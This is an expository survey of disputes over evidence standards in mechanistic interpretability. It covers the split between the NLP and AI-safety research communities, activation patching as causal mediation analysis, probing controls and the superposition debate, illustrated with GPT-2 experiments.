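# Critiques of the Standards of Evidence in Mechanistic Interpretability

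## The two research communities and the methods they share

Mechanistic interpretability (MI) is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by what its internal parts compute. Anyone with access to a trained network can read every number in it, but can't easily tell from those numbers why the network gives one answer rather than another. Some researchers study this out of scientific curiosity, and many also hope to catch dangerous behaviour in AI systems that testing outputs alone would miss.

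Two groups have worked on this problem for language models. One began in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text, and has published at academic conferences since about 2016. The other grew out of the AI-safety movement and a 2020 series of articles on image-recognition networks, and is often what people mean by "the MI community". Both fall within explainable AI (XAI), the wider field that builds and tests explanations of machine-learning models, often for the people who use them. The two groups share many methods but disagree about credit and evidence.

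### The methods, on one sentence

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as an English speaker would. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested the model on 100,000 sentences of this pattern. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The paper's main measure was the logit difference, the gap between the two names' raw scores before the model turns scores into probabilities. It averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

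GPT-2 small splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of 768 numbers at each position. Twelve layers read these lists in turn and add to them. In symbols, the list after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell,$$

where the attention part moves information between positions and the MLP part (a multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position on its own. *Activations* are the numbers that the network computes at any such internal point while it processes an input. Because the layers only ever add, researchers can split the final list into contributions from single components. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat this additivity as central to the whole approach.

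Each attention part consists of twelve *attention heads*. A head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of the information there. Researchers say it "attends to" the positions with large weights. At the final word "to", a few late heads put an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name and copy it towards the output. Wang and colleagues named them Name Mover Heads. They also checked that these heads copy names in general, and found the input name among the top five output candidates in over 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

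A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. For example, a probe can test whether the activations at the second "John" carry the information that this name has occurred before. Researchers collect activations from many sentences, some with a repeated name and some without, then train the classifier on part of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations carry the information, but not whether any later layer uses it.

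*Activation patching* tests a head's effect on the answer by replacing its activation. The researcher runs the model on a second sentence, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", and stores each head's activation. The researcher then runs the model on the Mary sentence again, replacing one head's activation with the stored one. If the logit difference falls, the head carried something the answer depended on. Wang and colleagues used a finer version, path patching, in which the replaced value acts only along chosen routes, for example from a head to the output without passing through other heads. Patching three late heads cut the logit difference sharply. Patching two others raised it, so those two had been lowering the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's. In a *knockout*, or ablation, the researcher replaces an activation with zero or with its average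 over many sentences.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components said to carry out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output to assemble a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. In their account, some heads mark that "John" occurs twice, others stop the Name Mover Heads from attending to it, and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name. They set three criteria for the circuit: it should do the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), contain everything the model uses for the task (completeness) and contain no unnecessary components (minimality). The circuit did better than a simpler candidate but failed the hardest tests. It also includes only attention heads, although the model could not do the task when all the MLP parts after the first layer were knocked out.

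Heads and neurons are units that the architecture supplies, and they need not match units of meaning. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is one answer to this. It is a second model that learns to rewrite an activation $a$ as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, by minimising

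$$\lVert a - \psi(\phi(a)) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \phi(a) \rVert_1 .$$

Here $\phi$ turns the activation into feature strengths, $\psi$ turns the strengths back into an activation, and the last term penalises using many features at once. For the Mary sentence, a researcher might hope to find a feature that is active only on repeated names, and would look for it by reading the texts on which each feature is strongest. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applied sparse features to the same task. By its scoring, GPT-2 small got 79.7% of the prompts right, which left enough failures to compare with the successes.

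### How the two communities formed

NLP researchers began publishing analyses of this sort around 2016, mostly on recurrent networks, which preceded today's transformers. The BlackboxNLP workshop, first held in November 2018, quickly became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020, ACL added a dedicated interpretability track to its main conference.

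NLP researchers also intervened on models' internal activations, in addition to training probes. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues took sentences such as "The mother behind the cars approves", set one neuron at a time to the value it would have had if the subject were "mothers", and measured how much the odds of "approves" versus "approve" changed. This is activation patching under a different name. Wang and colleagues presented path patching as a generalisation of earlier NLP work of this kind.

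The other community began by working with images. In March 2020, Chris Olah and his team at OpenAI opened the Circuits thread in the online journal *Distill* with *Zoom In*. They conjectured that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that similar circuits recur across networks. They also proposed treating interpretability as a natural science, whereas others wanted benchmarks or user studies. Researchers would make claims about small circuits, which an experimenter could falsify by editing the weights and checking whether the predicted change followed.

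The thread published articles until April 2021. Several of the researchers then moved to the AI company Anthropic, and a successor on language models, the Transformer Circuits thread, began in December 2021. Its March 2022 report described induction heads. Given "ABABA", heads working together find an earlier "A", look at the token that followed it, and predict "B".

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) tells this history from the NLP side. According to the paper, many who took up the new work came from outside NLP or outside machine learning altogether, drawn by the argument that language models posed an existential risk that deeper understanding could reduce. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some advised against publishing, for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities.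 Many NLP researchers did not know that this community existed.

In 2023, self-described mechanistic work reached ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, including the circuit for the Mary sentence. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, hosted its first MI workshop in 2024. By then, NLP researchers were publicly complaining that the newcomers had ignored earlier work.

Saphra and Wiegreffe call the split a historical accident. Circuit analysis departed from what most people did in computer vision, but in NLP its aims and methods continued existing research, and the newcomers did not engage with the people already doing it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, give much the same account from the perspective of explainable AI (XAI) and class MI as one branch of it. They also say both communities share the goal of AI safety. That fits the MI community better,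 since Saphra and Wiegreffe find worry about catastrophic risk mainly there and name curiosity and social responsibility as the motives everyone shares.

### What "mechanistic" means

Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to escape interpretability's bad reputation. Around 2018, the best-known way to interpret an image network was the saliency map, which marks the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Many of his colleagues at Google Brain had lost faith in saliency maps after they failed a series of tests. In 2024 posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint, Olah recalls a senior colleague telling him that "all interpretability is bullshit". He wanted a term that would get such people to look again because, unlike work on saliency maps, his research aimed to explain how a network's weights amount to an algorithm.

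The term then spread well beyond that purpose, and Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses:

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from input to output.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a network's internals, whether weights or activations.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research that comes from the MI community.
- **Broad cultural:** any research on interpreting AI, language models above all.

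Patching the Mary sentence is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense, while running a probe on it without intervening is mechanistic only in the broad technical sense. Whether either experiment is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense depends on who ran it.

Some researchers want to use the term "mechanistic" even more strictly. One proposal would require a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude induction heads because they are only part of such a path. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to be causal, falsifiable and about what is really in the model. In practice, however, usage has become looser. Neel Nanda, a leading MI researcher, counted activation patching as mechanistic in his 2022 guide to the field, but not ROME, a well-known project that used activation patching to edit facts in a model. Even gradient-based attribution, which includes saliency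 maps, has returned as an MI tool.

In their history, Saphra and Wiegreffe explicitly assign a paper to MI if its lead authors entered the field through the MI or alignment community, and to NLP interpretability if they have close ties to the ACL interpretability community. This rule suits a question about who read and cited whom, but it sorts papers by author rather than method, so two teams could run the same patching experiment with the same controls and be placed in different communities. It also partly determines the answer, because people defined as not having come up through ACL would be expected to know its literature less well. Researchers also move between the communities. Aaron Mueller co-wrote the 2021 agreement study and a 2026 paper on standards for mechanistic claims, and Saphra is a co-author of the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues. A charge that MI lacks some control therefore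 needs to be checked experiment by experiment.

### Four kinds of claim

Much of the dispute about evidence arises because researchers report results that support one kind of claim as if they supported another. Barez and colleagues address the most common case, pointing out that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than identifying the mechanism behind it. Four kinds of claim are worth distinguishing.

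A researcher might claim that information is present in a model's activations, for example that the activations at the second "John" reveal that the name is a repeat. A probe can support this claim if it works on new sentences and its accuracy comes from the activations rather than from the probe's own capacity to learn the task. This evidence is a correlation, so the model may never use the information.

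To show that a component such as an attention head affects the output, researchers need to intervene on it, for example with a patch or a knockout, on a stated set of prompts, and compare the effect with that of intervening elsewhere. This supports the claim that changing the head changes the answer, on average, on similar prompts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places claims about association and claims about intervention on different rungs of Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", where evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. A still higher rung covers whether the answer to a particular prompt would have been different if the head had behaved differently.

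A researcher who claims to have identified a mechanism says what each part does and that the model produces the behaviour in this way and not another. This claim needs evidence that the parts are both sufficient and necessary, and tests that would rule out rival explanations. Such evidence is hard to get. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Mover Heads in the Mary circuit, other heads that had not been doing the job took it over, so a knockout can make an important head look dispensable.

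A claim about what role a component plays needs a separate test. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that a head can matter for the output and carry readable information without having the role a researcher assigns to it, and calls for matched interventions before a role is named. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) also calls for a control that tests which variable the component carries, not merely whether something changed. For a head said to carry "which name is repeated", that could mean patching in an activation from a sentence where only the repeated name differs, and then one from a sentence where only the shop or the drink differs. The first patch should flip the answer and the second should not.

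A probe that flags harmful requests may be useful even if nobody knows why it works. The evidence that a method is useful is its performance on the task itself, compared with the best method that doesn't use the model's internals. Nanda and others argued in 2025 for judging interpretability mainly in this way. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a stand-in task carries over to the real one only if the method has picked up the right structure, and they point to SAE-based probes that failed when the data changed. Their objection is sound against untested extrapolation, but it is weaker when someone has also tested the method under the new conditions.

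In a pilot count of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues also found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. The figure depends on how they ranked verbs, since they put "encodes" in the top rank though many researchers use it loosely. They attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

### The charges

- **Credit:** MI researchers presented as new what NLP researchers had already published, and did not cite it.
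- **Patching:** they took over a method from causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not, without the assumptions that its conclusions need.
- **Probing:** they trained probes without the controls that NLP researchers had learned to require.
- **Attribution:** they rely on scores of the kind that had already misled users of saliency maps and attention weights.
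- **Identification:** they treat a circuit or feature that passes a test as the mechanism, when different explanations could pass the same test.
- **Selection:** they support general claims with examples picked because they look convincing.
- **Comparison:** they lack common benchmarks and seldom measure their methods against strong, simple alternatives.
- **The countercharge:** NLP and explainable-AI research often fell short of the same standards.

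## The charge that earlier work was ignored

### Who complained, and about what

In 2023, Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and other AI-safety researchers published a paper on *representation engineering*, a way of reading and steering language models through directions in their activations. Yonatan Belinkov, an NLP researcher and a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, called it important work on Twitter, but complained that it failed to engage with a large body of research from the previous five years, including direct precedents and better baselines (rival methods to compare against).

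Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint this post and several like it. Michael Saxon wrote that many people who study language models don't meaningfully engage with the ACL literature. Shauli Ravfogel said that one MI post didn't acknowledge that others had already published many of its claims, and that this was "not atypical". Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Tim Davidson found it both exciting and concerning to watch MI researchers rediscover manifolds, curved surfaces along which activations can lie. Saphra and Wiegreffe also quote the words "not new" from a post by Yoav Artzi as a comment on MI work, but Artzi was talking about an ability of language models, which reminded him of an example from a 2014 paper.

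Two researchers who share the complaint chose these few social-media posts, so no one can judge from them how common the problem was.

The most detailed complaint came from inside AI safety. In *EIS V*, Stephen Casper (2023) argued that safety researchers working on interpretability had cut themselves off from everyone else's work. Of the 21 subsections in a survey of interpretability methods he had co-written, only one was on circuits, and only four drew in significant part on work by the safety community. He had often heard people in that community advise newcomers to dive into projects rather than read the literature, and had heard them disparagingly call other people's work "traditional interpretability".

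These critics treat four different faults as one. A paper may fail to cite earlier work, which is unfair to the people who did it. It may give an existing idea a new name, so that someone searching for one term misses everything published under the other. It may repeat months of work that somebody else had already finished. Or it may miss a lesson that earlier researchers learned from their mistakes, such as the need for a control without which a method gives misleading results. Only the last fault makes the evidence worse. Unknowingly repeating an experiment wastes effort, but it also produces an independent replication.

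Most of the complaints concern credit, names and wasted effort. Casper, for example, thought that contrast-consistent search, a way of training a probe without labels, should have been called contrastive probing. He also objected to the presentation of the softmax linear unit, which Anthropic researchers designed in 2022 to make neurons in the same layer compete, so that each would be easier to interpret. Such competition is an old idea, and the image network AlexNet used a form of it in 2012, but that doesn't affect whether the softmax linear unit works. Two of the tweets concern evidence. Belinkov mentioned better baselines, and Ravfogel suspected that many findings in the post he criticised would have been the same without its autoencoder.

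### From a missing citation to weak evidence

To get from "they didn't cite us" to "their evidence is weak", a critic needs something like the following argument:

1. The new paper does not cite the earlier work.
2. Its authors did not know that work.
3. The earlier work contained a lesson that bears on the new experiment, such as a necessary control or a known way for the method to fail.
4. The authors did not work out the lesson for themselves, so their experiment lacks the control.
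5. With the control in place, the result would be weaker or would disappear.

Anyone can check the reference list, but a gap there doesn't establish that the researchers were ignorant of the earlier work. Researchers sometimes know a literature and judge it irrelevant, or are careless about citing it. Ignorance doesn't establish that a control is missing either, since people can reinvent a control as easily as a method. An experiment without a necessary control is weak whatever the researchers had read or cited. Still, a missing citation can help a reader decide what to check. If a group has not read the probing literature, it is sensible to check whether its probes have controls.

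Representation engineering is one example. In *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that an ordinary linear probe, an extremely well-known technique, seemed to read the model just as well as the new method did. He took this from a comparison in the representation engineering paper itself, so the researchers had not skipped the check. The comparison leaves the result about reading the model intact but reduces the credit due to the new method, and even that inference rests on one experiment whose details Greenblatt found confusing.

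Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest other lessons that the newcomers could have lost. In the 2010s, NLP researchers were excited to find that word vectors supported a kind of arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Critics soon noted that some interesting properties of these vectors did not correlate with how a model using them behaved. Others showed in 2017 that the vectors' geometry depended heavily on word frequency rather than meaning. Both warnings apply to anyone who finds a direction for "truth" or "sentiment" in a modern model and does no further tests. But Saphra and Wiegreffe also find that MI papers on attention patterns back up their readings with causal tests more often than papers from the older field do.

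### Superposition and the older literature

Casper's longest example is *superposition*, a good test because both sides published their reasoning. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, like the image neuron that responded to both cat faces and cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks store more features than they have dimensions, giving each feature a direction almost at right angles to the others. The features then interfere with each other a little, which does little harm if few are active at once.

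Much of this had precedents, as Casper recounts. In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe discussed how a group of neurons can represent more objects than it has members. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote about representations that "entangle" the factors behind the data, and a large literature on *disentanglement* followed. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proposed that the vector for a word with several meanings is a superposition of one vector per meaning, so the vector for "bank" would be roughly a weighted sum of a river vector and a money vector. They used the words "polysemous" and "superposition". Chris Olah and his co-authors described mixed neurons in 2017, and their 2020 paper *Zoom In* called them polysemantic and discussed superposition. According to Casper, these papers barely engaged with the entanglement literature and mentioned it only once, without a citation.

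Two years later, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) published the main MI paper on the subject, *Toy Models of Superposition*. They stated outright that the idea was not new, credited Arora's group with the earliest reference to it they knew of in artificial networks, and discussed Bengio, disentanglement, neuroscience and several branches of mathematics. They claimed only the first unambiguous demonstration of superposition in a neural network.

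They built networks so small that they could see everything. Each network received a list $x$ of artificial features, squeezed it into a shorter list $h$, and tried to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the network learns $W$ and $b$. The network had five dimensions to represent 20 features. When the features were always active, it kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the researchers made features rarer, it began to represent extra ones, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

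The smallest case shows why it matters that features are rarely active. Suppose a network must store two features in a single number. Each is active with probability $p$ and, when active, takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network can store $h = x_1 - x_2$ and read the features back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This is exact unless both are active, and the average squared error is $p^2/3$. Alternatively, the network can store only the first feature and always guess the average for the second, which gives an error of $p/3 - p^2/4$. If each feature is active 10% of the time, the error is about 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without. Sharing has the lower error of the two as long as features are active less than four sevenths of the time.

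Arora's group had inferred superposition from word vectors, without an independent record of what the vectors were made of. Elhage and colleagues put the features in themselves, so they could check what the network did with them. They also varied how rare and how important the features were, to map when superposition appears. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. The Redwood team also found that the conditions under which superposition appears changed considerably with the choice of activation function (the ReLU step above), and Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what carries over to real networks. This is a serious limit on the evidence, but it comes from the toy setting, and citing more earlier work would not remove it.

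The aims also differ. Disentanglement researchers usually train a new model so that one unit stands for rotation, another for lighting, and so on. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know why neurons in an ordinary network respond to mixtures of features. They suggested that superposition may be one reason disentanglement is hard.

An anonymous Twitter user complained in 2023 that Anthropic should ground its work in fields such as compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. The complaint is wrong about this paper, because Elhage and colleagues had used a known result from that field. The result says that the number of measurements needed to recover a list of $n$ numbers, at most $k$ of them non-zero, grows at least in proportion to $k\log(n/k)$. It follows that, for features of a given rarity, the number a network can represent grows only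 in proportion to its number of dimensions. After publication, however, they added connections that readers had sent them and thanked two people for pointing out other work they had "originally missed".

Olah (2023) went back to Thorpe in *Distributed Representations*, using his example of coloured shapes to argue that people used one term for two different strategies. Four colours and four shapes make 16 objects. A network could use one neuron for each object. It could use eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes, and combine them, which Olah calls composition. Or it could give each object its own pattern across just four neurons, which is superposition at its most extreme. Thorpe's codes seem to run along a single scale from local to distributed, whereas Olah treated composition and superposition as competing uses of the same space. He did not claim the idea was new and asked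 readers to send references if someone had said it before.

Casper's history therefore supports only a limited complaint about the 2017 and 2020 papers. He thinks their authors knew about the entanglement literature, so the argument fails at its second step. He also calls the 2022 paper's discussion of earlier work much more thorough, and he does not name any control from the older literature that the MI experiments lacked.

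A 2019 proof by Francesco Locatello and colleagues is a better candidate for a lost lesson than any Casper offers. It showed that no method can be guaranteed to find the true factors behind unlabelled data without assumptions about the model and the data. Casper quotes the paper only on the aims of disentanglement. Sparse autoencoders assume that features add up linearly and that few are active at a time, so the proof doesn't rule them out. But it does mean that a clean-looking set of features is no evidence that the assumptions hold. This is relevant to MI research after 2022, when researchers began to run sparse autoencoders on real models, whose true features nobody knows.

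### Circuit analysis and program synthesis

Casper also argued that circuit researchers were unwittingly doing *program synthesis*, the automatic writing of programs to fit a specification or a set of examples. To explain a circuit, a researcher has to guess what algorithm the network runs and then test the guess. Casper thought testing might be manageable, but guessing was the hard part and amounted to writing a program that matches the network. Program synthesis researchers had long known that this scales badly. In his view, MI researchers had avoided the difficulty by choosing behaviours so simple that a person could write the program by hand. He pointed them to existing methods that automatically turn networks into decision trees or short programs.

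One reader replied that the connection was possible but far from obvious, and that "reinventing" was much too strong a word. That seems right, since no circuit paper presented a known synthesis algorithm as its own. Casper had found an analogy similar to one MI researchers already used when they compared their work to recovering source code from a compiled program. Casper answered that they hadn't gotten any methods out of the comparison. This may have been good advice about tools, but it is not a reason to doubt a circuit that researchers have already tested. His evidence on difficulty also predates language models that program well.

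The same reader objected that toy problems have often led to theories that solved real ones. Casper agreed, but said that toy work should eventually lead to competitive engineering, and that he saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of circuits research.

### Replies to the charge

Some readers rejected the premise that reinvention is bad. One strongly downvoted the post, arguing that reframing has value, and linked to an essay that supported this with an example from the history of physics. Lagrange and Hamilton restated Newton's mechanics without adding new facts about the world, yet much of modern physics depends on their versions. Casper, posting as scasper, accepted that reframing can be productive but did not see the benefit in these cases. He thought the vocabulary of polysemanticity and superposition had created confusion and insularity.

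The defence is stronger for superposition than Casper allowed, because the new framing raised a question that disentanglement researchers had mostly not asked, and it led to experiments. Still, the physics example only supports reframing earlier work knowingly, since Lagrange knew he was reformulating Newton's mechanics.

Another commenter did not think it was necessarily bad for two groups to work on the same idea under different names. Casper replied that the difference in terminology had confused and limited him personally. He added that the disentanglement literature had produced a number of valuable methods for building more interpretable models, while the safety community had not. He objected to the early papers partly for their missing citations, but also because they had started a line of confusing and redundant work. The commenter still disagreed, answering that groups within a field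 normally overlap and use different terms. The commenter thought this becomes a problem when a group's isolation wastes resources, and that it was up to Casper to show that this had happened.

The same commenter argued that groups often publish on the same concept, but that doing exactly the same technical thing is much rarer than people think. A critic should therefore be able to name both the paper that presented a result as new and the earlier paper in which another group had published it. Casper did not meet this stricter test on superposition, because he pointed to no earlier version of the toy-model experiment.

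Other cases fit the charge more closely. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that Neel Nanda's guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Atticus Geiger led one of those groups. A reader who agreed with Casper suggested that Geiger's work also resembled causal scrubbing, a safety group's method for testing circuits, but admitted they had not looked closely.

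The test is fair for judging whether work was duplicated, but too strict for judging whether lessons were lost. A paper on a different task with a different model can still show that a method needs a control.

### Citation counts

There seems to be no published count of how often MI and NLP interpretability papers cite each other. Such a count would help measure the neglect. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that the language model readings in popular MI guides start with work from 2021 or 2022. This suggests neglect of earlier work, but the evidence comes from guides rather than research papers.

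A count would also need a comparison with other fields, since earlier work gets overlooked in all of them. *From Insights to Actions* (2024), a study of how interpretability research has influenced NLP, cites earlier work showing that most papers cited in NLP were published within the five years before the citing paper. By that standard, it is normal for a 2020 machine-learning paper to omit Bengio's work from 2012 or Thorpe's from 1989. Habit is a weaker excuse for omitting Arora's paper, which was four years old, and no excuse for the omissions Belinkov complained about, which were of work from the previous five years.

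### Absence on both sides

NLP researchers and safety forum authors were absent from each other's venues, the forums and the ACL conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that MI researchers may have taken the NLP researchers' absence as a lack of interest. ACL added to the separation by restricting when authors could post and publicise papers under review, and Saxon blamed such policies for driving young researchers away. ACL dropped the restriction in 2024. Belinkov publicly invited MI researchers to submit to ACL venues, and the 2023 BlackboxNLP workshop held a panel with some of them. Nanda conceded that MI researchers' efforts to reach academics had not extended to the specialist NLP venues.

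This spreads the blame for the split more evenly, but it doesn't fix a flawed experiment. If a probe needed a control that NLP researchers had published in 2019, it needed that control whether or not those researchers read LessWrong.

The split has since narrowed. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has Nanda, Casper and Geiger among its many co-authors.

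## Causal mediation analysis and activation patching

Activation patching is the strongest example behind the charge that MI researchers rediscovered existing methods, because the quantity it measures already had a name and a formula in *causal mediation analysis*. Statisticians developed this method for fields such as medicine, and NLP researchers applied it to language models in 2020. The intermediate variable that part of an effect passes through is called the *mediator*.

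### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Judea Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients, who then take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Comparing treated with untreated patients gives the drug's total effect. To separate out the aspirin's effect as the mediator, a researcher needs to know what would happen if patients took the drug without the extra aspirin, or the extra aspirin without the drug.

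Write $x^*$ for no treatment and $x$ for treatment. $Z_x$ is the amount of aspirin a patient takes when treated, and $Y_{x^*,Z_x}$ is the patient's health without the drug but with that amount of aspirin. Averaged over patients, the effects are

$$\text{total effect} = Y_x - Y_{x^*}$$

$$\text{natural direct effect} = Y_{x,Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = Y_{x^*,Z_x} - Y_{x^*}$$

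For the direct effect, patients get the drug but take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, they don't get the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. The effects are "natural" because each patient's own behaviour sets the dose of aspirin. Pearl calls the effect a controlled direct effect when the researcher picks one dose for everybody. James Robins and Sander Greenland had defined the natural direct effect in 1992 under the name "pure direct effect". According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl adopted their definition and changed the name.

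### Patching one attention head

The same definitions fit a language model. Let the clean prompt be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt is identical except that Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and the mediator is the activation of one attention head. A patching experiment then goes as follows:

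1. Run the corrupted prompt and record the score, $Y_{x^*}$.
2. Run the clean prompt, record the score, $Y_x$, and store the head's activation, $Z_x$.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with the stored activation in place of the head's own. The score is now $Y_{x^*,Z_x}$.
4. Subtract the score in step 1 from the score in step 3.

The result is the natural indirect effect for this pair of prompts. Its average over many pairs estimates the effect for all prompts of this kind.

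Suppose the score is −1 on the corrupted prompt, 3 on the clean prompt, and 2 when the head's clean activation is patched into the corrupted run. The total effect is 4 and the indirect effect is 3. Measuring the direct effect, which passes through the rest of the model, requires a separate run on the clean prompt with the head's corrupted activation. If that run scores 1, the direct effect is 1 − (−1) = 2. The two effects then sum to 5 rather than 4, so subtracting the indirect effect from the total would understate the direct effect.

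| | Head's activation from the corrupted run | Head's activation from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrupted prompt** | −1 | 2 |
| **Clean prompt** | 1 | 3 |

The mismatch arises because the head interacts with the rest of the model. Switching the head to its clean activation adds 3 to the score on the corrupted prompt but only 2 on the clean one. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the *reverse* change. Here the reverse change, switching the head to its corrupted activation on the clean prompt, lowers the score from 3 to 1, so the total is 2 − (−2) = 4. The direct and indirect effects would add up to the total in a linear system, where the reverse change has exactly the opposite effect, but neural networks are not linear.

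So a researcher who patches clean activations into corrupted runs would report 3 for this head, while one who patches corrupted activations into clean runs would report 2. Robins and Greenland gave the second quantity its own name, the total indirect effect.

Patching clean activations into a corrupted run can give very different results from patching corrupted activations into a clean run. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, patching one clean activation into the corrupted run fully restores the answer, while patching one corrupted activation into the clean run changes nothing. If the answer needs both heads, the clean patch changes nothing and the corrupted patch removes the answer. Pearl describes a similar case, in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone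 does nothing, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment works.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, a post mainly about a faster, gradient-based approximation, draws the same distinction in different terms. He says that patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether an activation is sufficient for the answer, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it matters, and he considers sufficiency much stronger evidence. That isn't always true, because when an answer needs two heads together, the sufficiency test misses both. Patching in both directions would catch this.

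### Which assumptions patching needs

Critics charge that MI adopted mediation analysis without the assumptions its conclusions need. In medicine, many of those assumptions exist because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Robins and Greenland pointed out that measuring the natural direct effect would require testing the same people twice. Pearl worked out when researchers can estimate it anyway. Roughly, they must have measured and accounted for every background variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome.

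A neural network doesn't have this problem. Researchers can run the same prompt repeatedly with any activation they choose and measure $Y_{x^*,Z_x}$ directly. This part of the criticism therefore fails, because an experimenter who patches a head does not need to assume that there are no hidden common causes.

The choice of prompts still limits what the result means. Both Mary prompts have two names and the same grammar, so patching between them can't find the heads that detect that a name should come next. Nanda makes this point about nearly the same pair. The replacement value also matters. Wang and colleagues found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on the activations' usual average. They instead replaced activations with averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which removed the information about which name was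 repeated but kept the information that a name belonged there.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the framework to language models. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was about 13.1/0.14 − 1 = 92.6.

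To measure a neuron's indirect effect, Vig et al. (2020) kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". They made 2,873 prompts by combining 17 templates with 169 professions. They also intervened on attention heads, using sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people.

Small parts of the model accounted for most of the bias. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them, and 4% of the neurons had as much effect as all the neurons. As a control, Vig and colleagues repeated the analysis on a GPT-2 small with random weights. The average total effect on the profession prompts fell from 112 to 0.12, and no small group of heads stood out. Two other models that predict the next word, as GPT-2 does, gave similar results for attention heads, while BERT and its relatives gave mixed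 results.

Vig and colleagues also looked for interactions. For attention heads, the separate indirect effects added up to within about 11% of the joint effect. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects added up to only 4.0, against 112.3 for all neurons together, and they concluded that neurons reinforce one another. Some of that gap may come from measuring effects as a ratio. Changes that add in logits multiply in a ratio, so many small, independent increases summing to 4.0 can compound to about $e^4 - 1 \approx 54$. Whether neurons appear to interact therefore depends partly on the scale used. The ratio is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other measures.

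### Interchange interventions

That year, Atticus Geiger's group used an early version of a related method to study how transformers judge whether one sentence follows from another when the sentences contain negation. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, the group then developed the theory and applied it to harder language tasks and computer vision.

The researcher begins with an algorithm that might describe what the network does, and matches one of the algorithm's variables to an activation. For the Mary prompt, the algorithm could be "find the name that occurs twice, then output the other one", with the repeated name as the variable. In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher replaces the activation with its value from another prompt and makes the corresponding change to the variable. If the repeated name is now "Mary", the algorithm outputs "John",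 and the network should too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the two outputs agree.

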